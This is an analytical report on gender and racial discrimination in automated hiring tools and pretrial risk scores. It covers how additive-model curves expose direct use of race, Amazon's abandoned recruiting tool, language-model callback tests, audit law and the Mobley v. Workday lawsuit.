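# Gender and racial discrimination in automated hiring and pretrial risk scores, and what the curves of an additive model can reveal

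## Risk scores, discrimination and additive models: the background

A risk score is a statistical model's numerical estimate of how likely some outcome is for a person, such as a new arrest or success in a job. Two cases shaped the public idea that such scores can discriminate. One is an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon that, according to press reports in 2018, marked down women's résumés. The other is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score for defendants that came under scrutiny in Broward County, Florida. In both cases, people outside the company wanted to know whether the tool relied on sex or race. That question has an unusually direct answer for additive models, because the prediction is a sum with one part for each input, and anyone who has the model can draw each part as a curve. This report is about how much such curves can reveal about discrimination in hiring and pretrial scoring.

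### How a scoring tool is made

A developer starts with records of past cases. Each person's record has inputs (age, prior arrests, degree, years of experience) and a label, the outcome the tool should learn to predict. A learning program then searches for a rule that predicts the label well from the inputs across all the past cases. The rule can then compute a score from a new person's inputs. The recruiter or judge usually sees the score, or a rank or category based on it, but not the rule.

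The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives a toy example of hiring. A committee has each applicant's college grades and interview score. It fits a linear formula to past hires, using their average performance review after two years as the label, then scores the new applicants and takes everyone above a cutoff. The applicants belong to two groups, and group membership is not an input to the formula. One group still gets through more often because its past members had higher reviews. Prejudiced managers, an unwelcoming workplace or unequal schooling years earlier could have produced that difference, and the data would look the same in each case.

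The label, the outcome a tool is trained to predict, deserves more suspicion than any of the inputs because errors in it carry straight into the tool's predictions. Developers of criminal risk scores use arrests because nobody can record who committed a crime, but arrests also depend on whom the police watch. Barocas and colleagues point out that failure to appear in court is a better label in this respect because a court can observe it directly. In hiring, developers have to define a "good employee" by something countable, such as review scores or sales closed, and these measures can reflect the prejudice of managers or customers.

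Old decisions cause similar trouble when they serve as the label. Barocas and Selbst (2015) gave an example in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges, a program trained on those decisions can learn to reject those graduates too, because it has no other standard of a good applicant. Barocas (2019) notes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that models trained on tainted examples appear to perform well under standard evaluation. An ordinary accuracy check does not reveal the problem because the held-back cases it uses come from the same records and carry the same prejudice.

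### Three senses of "discrimination"

Discrimination in the plainest sense is direct use, where the tool has sex or race among its inputs and changing that input changes the score. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) treats this as the easy case to detect, because the protected feature need only be present and used, which an investigator can establish by reading the code or by experiment. The nearest doctrine in US law is disparate treatment, which covers both formal use of a protected category and intentional discrimination by other means.

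A tool can also use proxies, inputs that carry information about sex or race without naming it. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that distance from home to work was among its best predictors. According to Barocas and Selbst, Evolv dropped the input because residential segregation ties distance to race, while other companies went on using it. There is a case for both choices, since a long commute gives people of any race a reason to quit but also carries information about race. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) count a neutral-looking practice as proxy discrimination only if it is useful at least partly *because* it disadvantages the protected group, and a firm can do this without knowing it. This definition is narrower than a correlation test, which most inputs would fail. One example from Barocas and colleagues is the age at which someone began programming, which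 is both related to gender and relevant to a programming job.

The remaining sense of discrimination concerns results, whatever the inputs were. One group may get fewer job offers or more high-risk labels, or the tool may make more mistakes about its members. US law addresses unequal results under disparate impact, where the dispute is over whether the disparity was unjustified or avoidable.

Unequal mistakes are less intuitive, so consider a hypothetical score that labels people in two groups, A and B, as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of people with the high label reoffend, as do 20% of those with the low label. The score is calibrated because each label means the same risk in both groups. Suppose also that 50 of 100 people in group A get the high label, compared with 25 of 100 in group B.

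| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 40 | 30 |
| People who do not reoffend | 60 | 70 |
| Of those who do not, number with the high label | 20 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |

Among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to have had the high label. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who had the low label, is 25% in group A and 50% in group B. The score does not use group membership. The gap comes from the different base rates, 40% in group A and 30% in group B. Barocas and colleagues explain that a calibrated model will in general have unequal error rates whenever base rates differ.

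### The additive model

An additive model, also called a generalized additive model or GAM, predicts with a constant plus one separate contribution from each input. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, write it this way:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta + f_1(x_1) + \cdots + f_K(x_K)$$

The $x$'s are the $K$ inputs and $y$ is the label, say 1 for a person who reoffends and 0 for one who does not. $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected value of the label, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of yes. $\beta$ is the constant. Each $f$ is a shape function, which takes the value of one input and returns that input's contribution. Plotted against the input, it is a curve or, for a category such as race, a set of steps with one height per category.

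A sum of contributions can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so the model adds on a different scale, and the link function $g$ converts probabilities to that scale. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual scale is log-odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. At 45% the log-odds are about −0.20, and at 90% about +2.20. A sum $s$ converts back to the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Adding on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds, so a curve with height $h$ at some point multiplies the odds by $e^h$ there.

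Logistic regression, the usual method behind older risk scores, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In other additive models the curves can bend, so the contribution of age might fall steeply from 18 to 25 and then level off. Some programs build the curves from small decision trees and others from small neural networks, but the finished models work alike. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation for one widely used version, describes each curve as a lookup table. The model looks up one number per input, adds the numbers and converts the total into a prediction.

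Some additive models also include contributions from a few pairs of inputs, such as age and race. A reader then needs the pair plots as well as the race curve, because the difference between two racial groups may vary with age.

*On Bayesian Generalized Additive Models* (2023) points out that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the heights of the curves, so modellers set them by convention. Agarwal and colleagues subtract from each curve its average over the training data and use $\beta$ for the overall level. A positive value on a curve then raises the prediction relative to the baseline, and a negative value lowers it.

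### Reading a race curve

In a hypothetical model with four inputs, two defendants differ only in race. The race curve's value is +0.10 for one defendant's group and −0.12 for the other's.

| Contribution | First defendant | Second defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Age 24 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| One prior arrest | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Misdemeanour charge | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Race | −0.12 | +0.10 |
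| Sum, in log-odds | −0.20 | +0.02 |
| Predicted risk | 45% | 50.5% |

The gap between the steps is 0.22. Since $e^{0.22}$ is about 1.25, being in the second defendant's group multiplies the odds by about 1.25, which raises a risk of 45% to about 50.5%. If a court treated everyone above 50% as high risk, only the second defendant would be classified that way.

The multiplier is the same for everybody in this model, but the change in percentage points depends on where a person starts. Someone at 5% would move only to about 6.2%, and someone at 90% to about 91.8%. A race gap shifts the percentage most for people near the middle of the scale.

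The useful information is in the gap between the groups, and their separate heights can mislead. With two groups, steps of +0.10 and −0.12 average to zero when the first group makes up about 55% of the records. If it made up 80%, centring would put the same gap at +0.044 and −0.176. The plot would then seem to show almost no effect on the majority and a large discount for the minority, although the difference in treatment would be the same.

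A gap of 0.22 means that two people of different races, with the same values on all the other inputs, get predictions 0.22 apart in log-odds. The gap measures the model's direct use of race, but it does not show that race causes the outcome. If the outcome is a new arrest, heavier policing of one group could produce the gap without any difference in behaviour. So could anything correlated with race but missing from the inputs, such as income or neighbourhood. Barocas and colleagues describe a medical model that predicted lower pneumonia risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, and the likely reason was that asthmatic patients were more often treated in hospital. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) also found, in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, that additive models of similar accuracy can produce quite different race curves from the same records, with no easy way to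 judge which is closer to the causes.

The curves are less informative about the other senses of discrimination. A curve for commuting distance shows exactly how distance affects the score, but not how much of distance's predictive value comes from its link with race. The curves also do not show error rates, which have to be calculated by comparing the scores with what people went on to do.

### Exact curves and after-the-fact plots

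The table above reproduces the model's actual prediction using only numbers read off the curves. This is what Agarwal and colleagues mean when they call the graphs of an additive model an "exact description" of how it computes. The constant, the curves and any pair plots make up the whole model. *BAM* (2026), which proposes restricting the curves to simple formulas, fairly objects that free-form curves can still be hard to interpret on their own.

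Many accurate models are not additive. In a large ensemble of decision trees or an ordinary neural network, the effect of race on the score may depend on age, charge and every other input, so the model contains no single race curve, and analysts draw one after training. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes such post-hoc methods as approximating a black box from its record of inputs and outputs.

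Analysts often use a partial dependence plot to examine a model. To make one for race, an analyst takes everyone in the records, sets race to the first group for all of them while leaving the other inputs alone, and averages the model's predictions. The analyst repeats this for each other group and plots the averages. The averaging can hide effects that cancel out. For example, a black box might add ten percentage points of risk to one group's members under 30 and subtract ten points from its older members. If half the people in the records are under 30, the plot for race is flat, even though race changed the score of every member of that group.

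Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much partial dependence plots lose by trying to rebuild the predictions of black-box models from their explanations. They took 13 real datasets and four types of black-box model, read off each input's effect, added the effects up and compared the sums with the model's own output on fresh cases. They scored the match with R², which is 1 when the sums reproduce the output perfectly and 0 when they do no better than the average prediction. Partial dependence plots reached 0.70. SHAP and LIME, which split individual predictions into contributions from each input, reached 0.80 and 0.54. Part of the shortfall came from the scale of the curves, and giving each curve its own fitted multiplier brought all the methods to between 0.76 and 0.82. An additive model rebuilt from its own curves, in log-odds,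 would score exactly 1.

Some of the loss comes from interactions, which are effects that depend on combinations of inputs and that no set of one-input curves can represent. Correlated inputs add another distortion, because partial dependence evaluates the model on combinations that hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with twenty prior convictions. None of the 13 datasets concerned defendants or job applicants, so the figures may not apply to them. Still, with losses of this size, the curves could easily miss or distort a race effect as modest as the one in the table.

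The fault lies more in applying additive explanations to non-additive models than in the explanation methods themselves. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that when a model is additive, the standard form of SHAP returns the model's own centred contribution for each feature.

Using an additive model from the start avoids the approximation but loses some accuracy. The loss was small on the yes-or-no tasks in Selbæk and Hammer's study, where the black boxes averaged an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes got 0.900. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

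An additive model's curves exactly describe only that model. No outsider has inspected the curves of Amazon's tool or of COMPAS. Most of the published "COMPAS" curves come from models that researchers trained on the Broward records, the data on defendants that the news organisation ProPublica released in 2016. Any conclusion about COMPAS itself drawn from these curves is therefore an inference.

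## The reports on Amazon's recruiting tool

Nearly everything public about Amazon's tool comes from one Reuters article, Jeffrey Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Dastin spoke to five people familiar with the project, who asked for anonymity. By their account, Amazon began building programs in 2014 to review job applicants' résumés. It gave the work to a team in its Edinburgh engineering office that grew to about a dozen people. The team aimed to build software that could crawl the web and pick out people worth recruiting. Some of the sources said the tool scored candidates from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon's site. One said the hope was to give the engine 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people.

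The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models looked for patterns in résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015, Dastin reports, the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. One source added that it favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

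Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but the sources said the programs could still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. They also said that, because of problems with the data, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned almost random results. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

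### How a model learns to mark down a word

Dastin does not mention a field for sex among the inputs, but a résumé model can penalise the word "women's" without one. Suppose an employer has 10,000 past résumés, each labelled by whether the person got the job, and 1,000 did. The program turns each résumé into a list of yes-or-no inputs, one for each term it tracks. The model gives each term a weight, then adds a constant and the weights of the terms that are present to get the log-odds of a hire. This is an additive model in which every curve has two steps, one for "absent" and one for "present".

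Suppose "women's" appears on 200 of the résumés. Training starts with every term's weight at zero, so the model gives everyone the same 10% chance of being hired and predicts 20 hires among those 200. If the employer hired only 10 of them, the predictions for this group are too high, and lowering the weight on "women's" improves the fit. The program keeps lowering it until the model predicts 10 hires. If nothing else on the résumés accounts for the shortfall, the weight ends up at about −0.76, which cuts the odds of being hired by slightly more than half.

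The program penalizes "women's" only because the word appears on 1% of the successful résumés and 2.1% of the unsuccessful ones. It needs no information about what the word means. Every later applicant who uses the word gets the same penalty, whatever the reasons for the old decisions.

The same arithmetic fits other details in the Reuters article. Dastin's sources said the models gave little weight to skills common across IT applicants, such as writing code in various languages. A skill that nearly everyone lists is about as common among people the company hired as among those it rejected, so its weight is near zero. A verb that men use more often gets a positive weight if the company hired men at a higher rate.

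Dastin's explanation, that most of the résumés came from men, is incomplete for a model of this kind. The penalty comes from a lower success rate for résumés with the word "women's", not from a shortage of women among the applicants. If the hypothetical employer had hired 20 of the 200 people whose résumés included the word, the same 10% as everyone else, the weight on "women's" would have been exactly zero, even though the word was on only 2% of résumés.

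Under a different design, a shortage of women among existing employees can be enough to bias a hiring tool. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a piece for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes software that received the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers and looked for similar ones. She argues that reproducing the make-up of the current workforce is "virtually guaranteed" with that approach. If "women's" appeared on 1% of the engineers' résumés and 3% of those in the wider pool that the software searches, a model trained to tell the two sets apart would give the word a weight of about −1.1, even if Amazon had treated every past applicant fairly.

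Dastin does not report what label the models used, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. The difference affects what we can conclude about Amazon. Under the first design, a penalty would mean that résumés with the word had done worse in Amazon's past selection, because of prejudice or something correlated with the word. Under the second, it could simply mean that few women worked at Amazon.

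Chance may also have played a part. With 50,000 terms and a separate model for each function and location, many terms must have appeared on only a handful of the résumés behind any one model. Suppose five graduates of some college had applied for one kind of job at an employer that hires 10% of applicants. The employer would reject all five 59% of the time even if the college made no difference. Without a limit on the model's weights, training would then lower that college's weight indefinitely. Developers normally limit the weights to prevent this, but nobody has disclosed whether Amazon's team did. Weights learned from so few cases would help explain why the results looked almost random, and perhaps the treatment of the two colleges.

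None of this surprised specialists. Barocas and Selbst had used the rejection of graduates from women's colleges as their example of the problem well before the Reuters article appeared.

### How good the evidence is

The claim that the tool had a gender problem is fairly well supported. Five insiders talked to Reuters, the details are specific, and Amazon did not deny the bias. A source at Amazon played down the tool's importance to The Verge, but conceded the problem by saying that the gender issue "was eventually fixed".

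The size of the penalty on the word "women's" is unknown. Amazon has not published the models, the training data or any error rates, and Dastin does not say how many stars the word took off a rating or how many applicants it affected. Most women's résumés probably do not contain the word, so even a large penalty could have barely changed women's average score. The statement that the ratings were not gender-neutral is broader and more serious, but it also comes without numbers. The claim that the tool favoured certain verbs comes from only one person.

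It is also unclear how the team found the penalties. If the models were additive, somebody could have looked up the weight on "women's" directly. Reading all the weights would have been much harder, since 500 models with 50,000 terms each would have had 25 million. A person checking for sex discrimination would think of "women's" early but might never think of "captured". The team could equally have noticed low scores for women and traced them back to the words. Nihar Shah, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that making such an algorithm really interpretable was "still quite far off". That is fair for many text models but not for one that adds up a weight per word, and there is no public information on which kind Amazon had.

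The main factual dispute is whether recruiters used the scores. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on the rankings. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", and gave no further detail. Reuters noted that the company did not deny recruiters had seen the recommendations. Amazon seems to have issued its denial after the story was first published, because the version in Arab News, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), includes only Amazon's refusal to comment on the tool and a line about its commitment to diversity.

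Both accounts could be literally true. If the software suggested people for recruiters to approach, those people were not yet candidates, and looking through a list of them might not count as evaluating anyone. The tool could still have done harm, because a woman whom it ranked low might never have heard from Amazon and would have had no rejection to complain about. The recruiters may also have only glanced at the output of a trial and ignored it, which would fit with the poor quality of the recommendations. The public record does not show which of these happened, and it includes no named applicant who lost a job because of the tool.

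The reports have a smaller disagreement about the repair. Dastin's sources thought that neutralising particular terms left open the possibility of other discrimination, while The Verge's source considered the problem fixed. The two claims may be compatible, since the team could have removed every penalty it knew about while others remained. Fortune went further than either in the headline of Meyer's *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (2018), which said Amazon reportedly did so because it "Couldn't Stop the Tool from Discriminating Against Women". The Reuters text supports a weaker claim, that the team could not be sure it had stopped the discrimination.

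It is unclear whether discrimination ended the project. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) attributes the decision to discrimination in its title, but the article gives many reasons, including that the tool never returned strong candidates. It also reports that the project never got past a trial phase. The Verge's source likewise mentioned several reasons. A tool that recommended unqualified people almost at random would have been worth scrapping even if it had treated men and women identically.

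Other retellings have added details that the Reuters article does not support. Goodman writes that Amazon dropped the project after a year, but by Dastin's dates the team ended about two years after it started. Goodman also writes that Amazon "stopped using" the software, which suggests that it had been in regular use. Silicon Republic's *It turns out Amazon's AI hiring tool discriminated against women* (2018) describes Dastin's five "people familiar with the effort" as five machine-learning specialists. In a business-school teaching case, *Automated Hiring at Amazon* (Wicks, Budd and colleagues, 2021), the tool hires people, who perform exceptionally well and are almost all men. No source in the Reuters article said that Amazon hired anyone based on the scores. The publisher labels the case as fictionalised, but a student could easily remember it as fact.

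### Amazon's later hiring tools

One of Dastin's sources said Amazon kept a "much-watered down version" of the engine for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

In November 2022, the news site Recode obtained a confidential 2021 Amazon paper that revealed a later system. Recruiting News Network's *Are laid off Amazon recruiters being replaced by robots* (2022) gives its internal name as Automated Applicant Evaluation. According to ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign*, the system predicts which applicants for certain corporate and warehouse jobs will succeed and sends them to an interview without a recruiter's involvement. It identifies them by looking for applications that resemble the résumés of high-performing current employees. ERE describes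 it as a newer version of the tool that had discriminated against women, though it is unclear whether the two share any code.

When a model looks for people who resemble current employees, a shortage of women among those employees can be enough to create a penalty. Using only high performers as the comparison group filters out bad hires, but it cannot add good people whom Amazon never hired. The leaked paper reported that the model was about as precise as the manual process and was "not evidencing adverse impact", meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. A model could penalise particular words and still have no adverse impact if other terms made up the difference. The quoted passage gives no selection rates, so outsiders cannot check the claim about adverse impact.

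Amazon has since described its hiring tools in an undated article on its corporate website. For "some specific types of roles", machine learning picks out applicants who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés. Everyone else's application goes to a recruiter. According to the article, then, the software can advance applicants but never reject them. This is a real safeguard, but a limited one when interviews or jobs are scarce, because applicants the software passes over have to compete for the remaining places.

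The article also says that Amazon studies each tool before launch to make sure it benefits different groups similarly, then monitors whether outcomes are comparable across gender and race. It adds that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when the company uses the screening tool. This is more than Amazon ever said about the 2014 project, and monitoring outcomes is a sensible way to catch a repeat. But the article gives no numbers, does not name the roles and does not mention an outside audit.

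In April 2026 Amazon began offering hiring software to other employers. Its cloud division, AWS, announced the product in *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026). The software interviews candidates by voice, gives them assessments and scores them. AWS says "decades of Amazon's hiring science" informed it. Pasquale DeMaio, an AWS vice president, said in TechTarget's *Amazon Connect Talent* that AWS based the product on Amazon's own AI hiring systems, and called the AI "less judgmental" than humans. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amazon had used its hiring science internally to "systematically reduce bias", again without figures.

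GeekWire reports that the new product is meant for high-volume hiring in fields such as retail and logistics, and that it strips out names and résumés, so that recruiters see only anonymised scores and transcripts. Unlike the old tool, it therefore cannot mark down a résumé for mentioning a "women's chess club". In a voice interview, however, listeners can often guess a speaker's sex, and candidates may mention a women's team or a career break. Neither the announcement nor the product page specifies whether the scoring uses the sound of the voice or only the words.

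The product page, AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent*, promises recruiters "nothing hidden, everything explainable", with a transcript, notes and job-related reasoning for each score. A recruiter can catch plain mistakes by comparing that reasoning with what the candidate said. Unlike an additive model's curves, however, the written reasons do not let a recruiter reproduce the score by adding them up or work out what score someone of the other sex would have received for the same answers.

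## Matched-applicant tests, audits and lawsuits on hiring tools

Without help from insiders like those at Amazon, outsiders can still give a hiring tool applications that differ in one detail and compare the scores. They can also count whom the tool selects, or sue and demand the records.

### Tests with matched applicants

Researchers first used matched-applicant tests on human recruiters. They send employers pairs of applications that match in everything except a sign of race or sex, often the name, and count the replies. Because the applications otherwise match, only that sign can explain a consistent difference in replies. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) describes well-known studies in which Black applicants heard back less often than otherwise identical white applicants. Most field experiments on sex found discrimination against women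 in male-dominated jobs and against men in female-dominated jobs.

With software, a tester can run far more pairs. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) showed six open language models the titles and descriptions of 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal. For each advertisement, they asked which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview, then asked again with the candidates in reverse order. The table gives the percentage of answers that picked the woman, with a simple average of the two orders in the last column.

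| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 87.3 | 99.2 | 93 |
| Llama 3 | 73.2 | 99.5 | 86 |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 70 |
| Ministral | 1.4 | 99.9 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0 | 41.1 | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 18 |

Ministral was responding almost entirely to word order. It would have appeared extremely biased against women if tested only in the original order, and against men if tested only in the other. The averages show three models favouring women, two favouring men and Ministral about even. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which says that most of the models tend to favour men.

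The abstract's claim about pay is better supported. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cutoff so that it picked women for half the jobs, then compared the advertised wages. Five of the six models picked women for the lower-paid jobs. The gap was about 9% for Granite and Llama 3.1. For Ministral, the women's jobs paid less than half as much as the men's, but that figure is hard to trust because Ministral is sensitive to word order. Llama 3 picked women for the better-paid jobs, with a gap of about 15%. Even for Llama 3.1, which word order hardly affected, the choices varied by occupation. It picked the woman for 31% of construction and extraction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs.

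These percentages don't measure how strongly a model favors one sex. Suppose a model rates every man at 70.1 and every woman at 70.0. If it has to choose between a man and a woman, it picks the man every time, and the female callback rate is zero. If it scores applicants separately and the employer interviews everyone above 60, both get interviews. The candidates in this test also had no résumés, so the model had only a title to use. A real screening tool has much more information, which could weaken the effect of sex or give it more ways to influence the score.

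A model's choices also depend on its instructions. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama 3.1 to act as a disagreeable person, it declined to choose for 64% of the advertisements and picked the woman in 11% of the rest. With a persona high in openness to new experience, it picked the woman 95% of the time. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and outsiders rarely know which prompt a vendor uses. The six models also date from 2024 and are far weaker than those available to vendors now.

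Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi summarise three earlier tests for racial bias, which had different results. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models recommended speakers of African American English for less prestigious jobs. Veldanda and colleagues (2023) found no evidence of racial or gender bias across teaching, construction and information technology. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found that models rated women and racial minorities more highly for school teaching posts. All three could be right, since they used different models, jobs and signs of race. Choosing a sign of race is difficult because a first name or dialect can also suggest social class, so the test measures the effect of the name or dialect rather than of race alone.

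If race is an explicit input, the tester can change it directly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) does this with US census records, treating an income above $50,000 as equivalent to passing a screening round. About 25% of the white people in the records had such an income, compared with 15% of everyone else. Barach's program scores a person, sets sex, race and age to the values of the better-off groups, and scores the person again. If the decision changes from reject to advance, the program counts the person as harmed. Reviewing the 5% of cases with the most suspicious shifts found 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% for a review guided by group membership.

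That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the same swap both ranks the cases and defines who counts as harmed. The test changes sex, race and age together, so the result does not isolate the effect of race, and nobody in the records was applying for a job. But the procedure is sound, and it requires only two runs of the scoring tool per person and no knowledge of how the tool works.

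### Gender cues in recommendation letters

A swap test covers only the signs that the tester thinks to change. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) instead removed the obvious signs of sex from real letters and looked, term by term, for any that remained.

Researchers took 8,992 letters for applicants to a US anaesthesiology training programme, 31% of them for women. They replaced names with placeholders and every male word with its female counterpart, such as "he" with "she" and "father" with "mother". They then trained three language models to predict the applicant's sex from the altered text. The smallest, DistilBERT, was right 63% of the time, compared with 99.9% on the unaltered letters.

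Alexander and colleagues call 63% accuracy well above chance, but a program that always answered "male" would score 69%. Their other measure, macro F1, is fairer because it averages a score for each sex, so the larger group cannot dominate. Random guessing in the right proportions would score about 0.50, and DistilBERT scored 0.577. It labelled 40% of the women's letters as female and about 26% of the men's, so the letters still carried a weak signal of sex.

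Alexander and colleagues used SHAP to find which words in the letters the models relied on to predict sex. "Humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children" made the models more likely to predict a woman, and "respectful", "humble", "military" and "combat" a man. The researchers then blanked out the ten strongest nouns, verbs and adjectives for each sex in all the letters and retrained the models.

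| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 63.3% | 59.7% | 0.577 | 0.550 |
| RoBERTa | 61.0% | 58.5% | 0.553 | 0.550 |
| Llama 2 | 61.2% | 69.0% | 0.561 | 0.408 |

Blanking the words made little difference for DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The test set had only about 900 letters, some 280 of them for women, so chance could account for much of the small drop in DistilBERT's score. Llama 2's macro F1 fell sharply but its accuracy rose, and both final figures are exactly what a program gets by labelling every letter male. Perhaps the blanking removed every cue that Llama 2 could use, but it seems more likely that the retraining failed, since the other two models could still find a signal in the same letters.

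The experiment suggests that the signal is spread thinly over many words. In a separate check, Alexander and colleagues blanked single words and counted how many of DistilBERT's answers changed. Blanking "leadership", one of the more influential terms, changed about nine answers from male to female and three the other way. A reader of an additive model would not need SHAP but would still face a long list of weak cues, few of which would look suspicious alone. This is a good reason to doubt that Amazon's engineers could have made their tool neutral by editing the terms they had noticed.

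Some of the cues also convey facts about the applicant. A letter that mentions combat probably describes someone who served in the military, and a selection committee might reasonably care about that. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that removing such words hides good qualities and relevant experience. They had no data on which applicants the programme accepted, so the study tests whether an applicant's sex can be inferred from a letter and provides no evidence that anyone used that information.

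### Impact ratios and New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 uses a cruder measure, based only on who gets selected. Barach describes its main requirement as a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, which must report selection rates and impact ratios. Employers must publish a summary of the results.

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool advances 10 of 20 men and 4 of 10 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing US test for adverse impact, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, so this tool just passes. The ratio means very little when there are few applicants, because advancing one fewer woman here would have lowered it to 0.60.

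Even in large samples, the ratio depends on where people choose to apply as well as on how the tool behaves. In this hypothetical example, an employer uses one tool for two jobs.

| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Office manager | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Both jobs | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Within each job, the tool advances men and women at the same rate. The combined impact ratio for women is 18/42, or 0.43, because most of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. An audit that pooled the two jobs would report a serious disparity that separate audits would not find. A published ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which applicants the auditor combined.

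Barach complains that these figures don't show an employer with a bad ratio which decisions or inputs produced it. That's true, and it limits what the employer can repair. For an outsider, though, the ratio has a great advantage over a matched test because it describes real applicants and the tool as the employer uses it.

Employers have had little reason to fear the law so far. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found the city's enforcement inadequate. When an employer's bias audit is missing, outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or does not use a tool that the law covers.

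### Mobley v. Workday

The largest legal test of hiring software in the United States is a lawsuit against Workday, whose platform many employers use to receive and screen applications. Derek Mobley filed it in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized his account in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, from which software could infer his race and approximate age. He alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and screened him out because of his race,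 age and disability.

These are all allegations, and at this stage of a case the judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. On that basis, Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to go ahead in July 2024. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

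The harder legal question was whether a software company can be liable when employers do the hiring. Lin decided that it can be if employers have delegated to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision, whereas Workday's tools allegedly do. Lin gave the example of a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not have intended it, and if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

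Mobley's lawyers cited Amazon's abandoned tool, and in this ruling Lin accepted it as part of the support for a plausible link between screening software and unequal results. That was enough to let the claim proceed, but it is not evidence of what Workday's software does.

Mobley's 100 straight rejections point to a common cause, but it could be something other than his race, age or disability. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had had an independent 7.6% chance, the chance of 100 straight rejections would be roughly 1 in 2,700. But one person's applications are not independent, since a gap in the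 résumé or a preference for very competitive jobs would hurt all of them. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. strongly suggests automation, but a simple rule such as "must hold a certain licence" could have produced it as quickly as a learned score.

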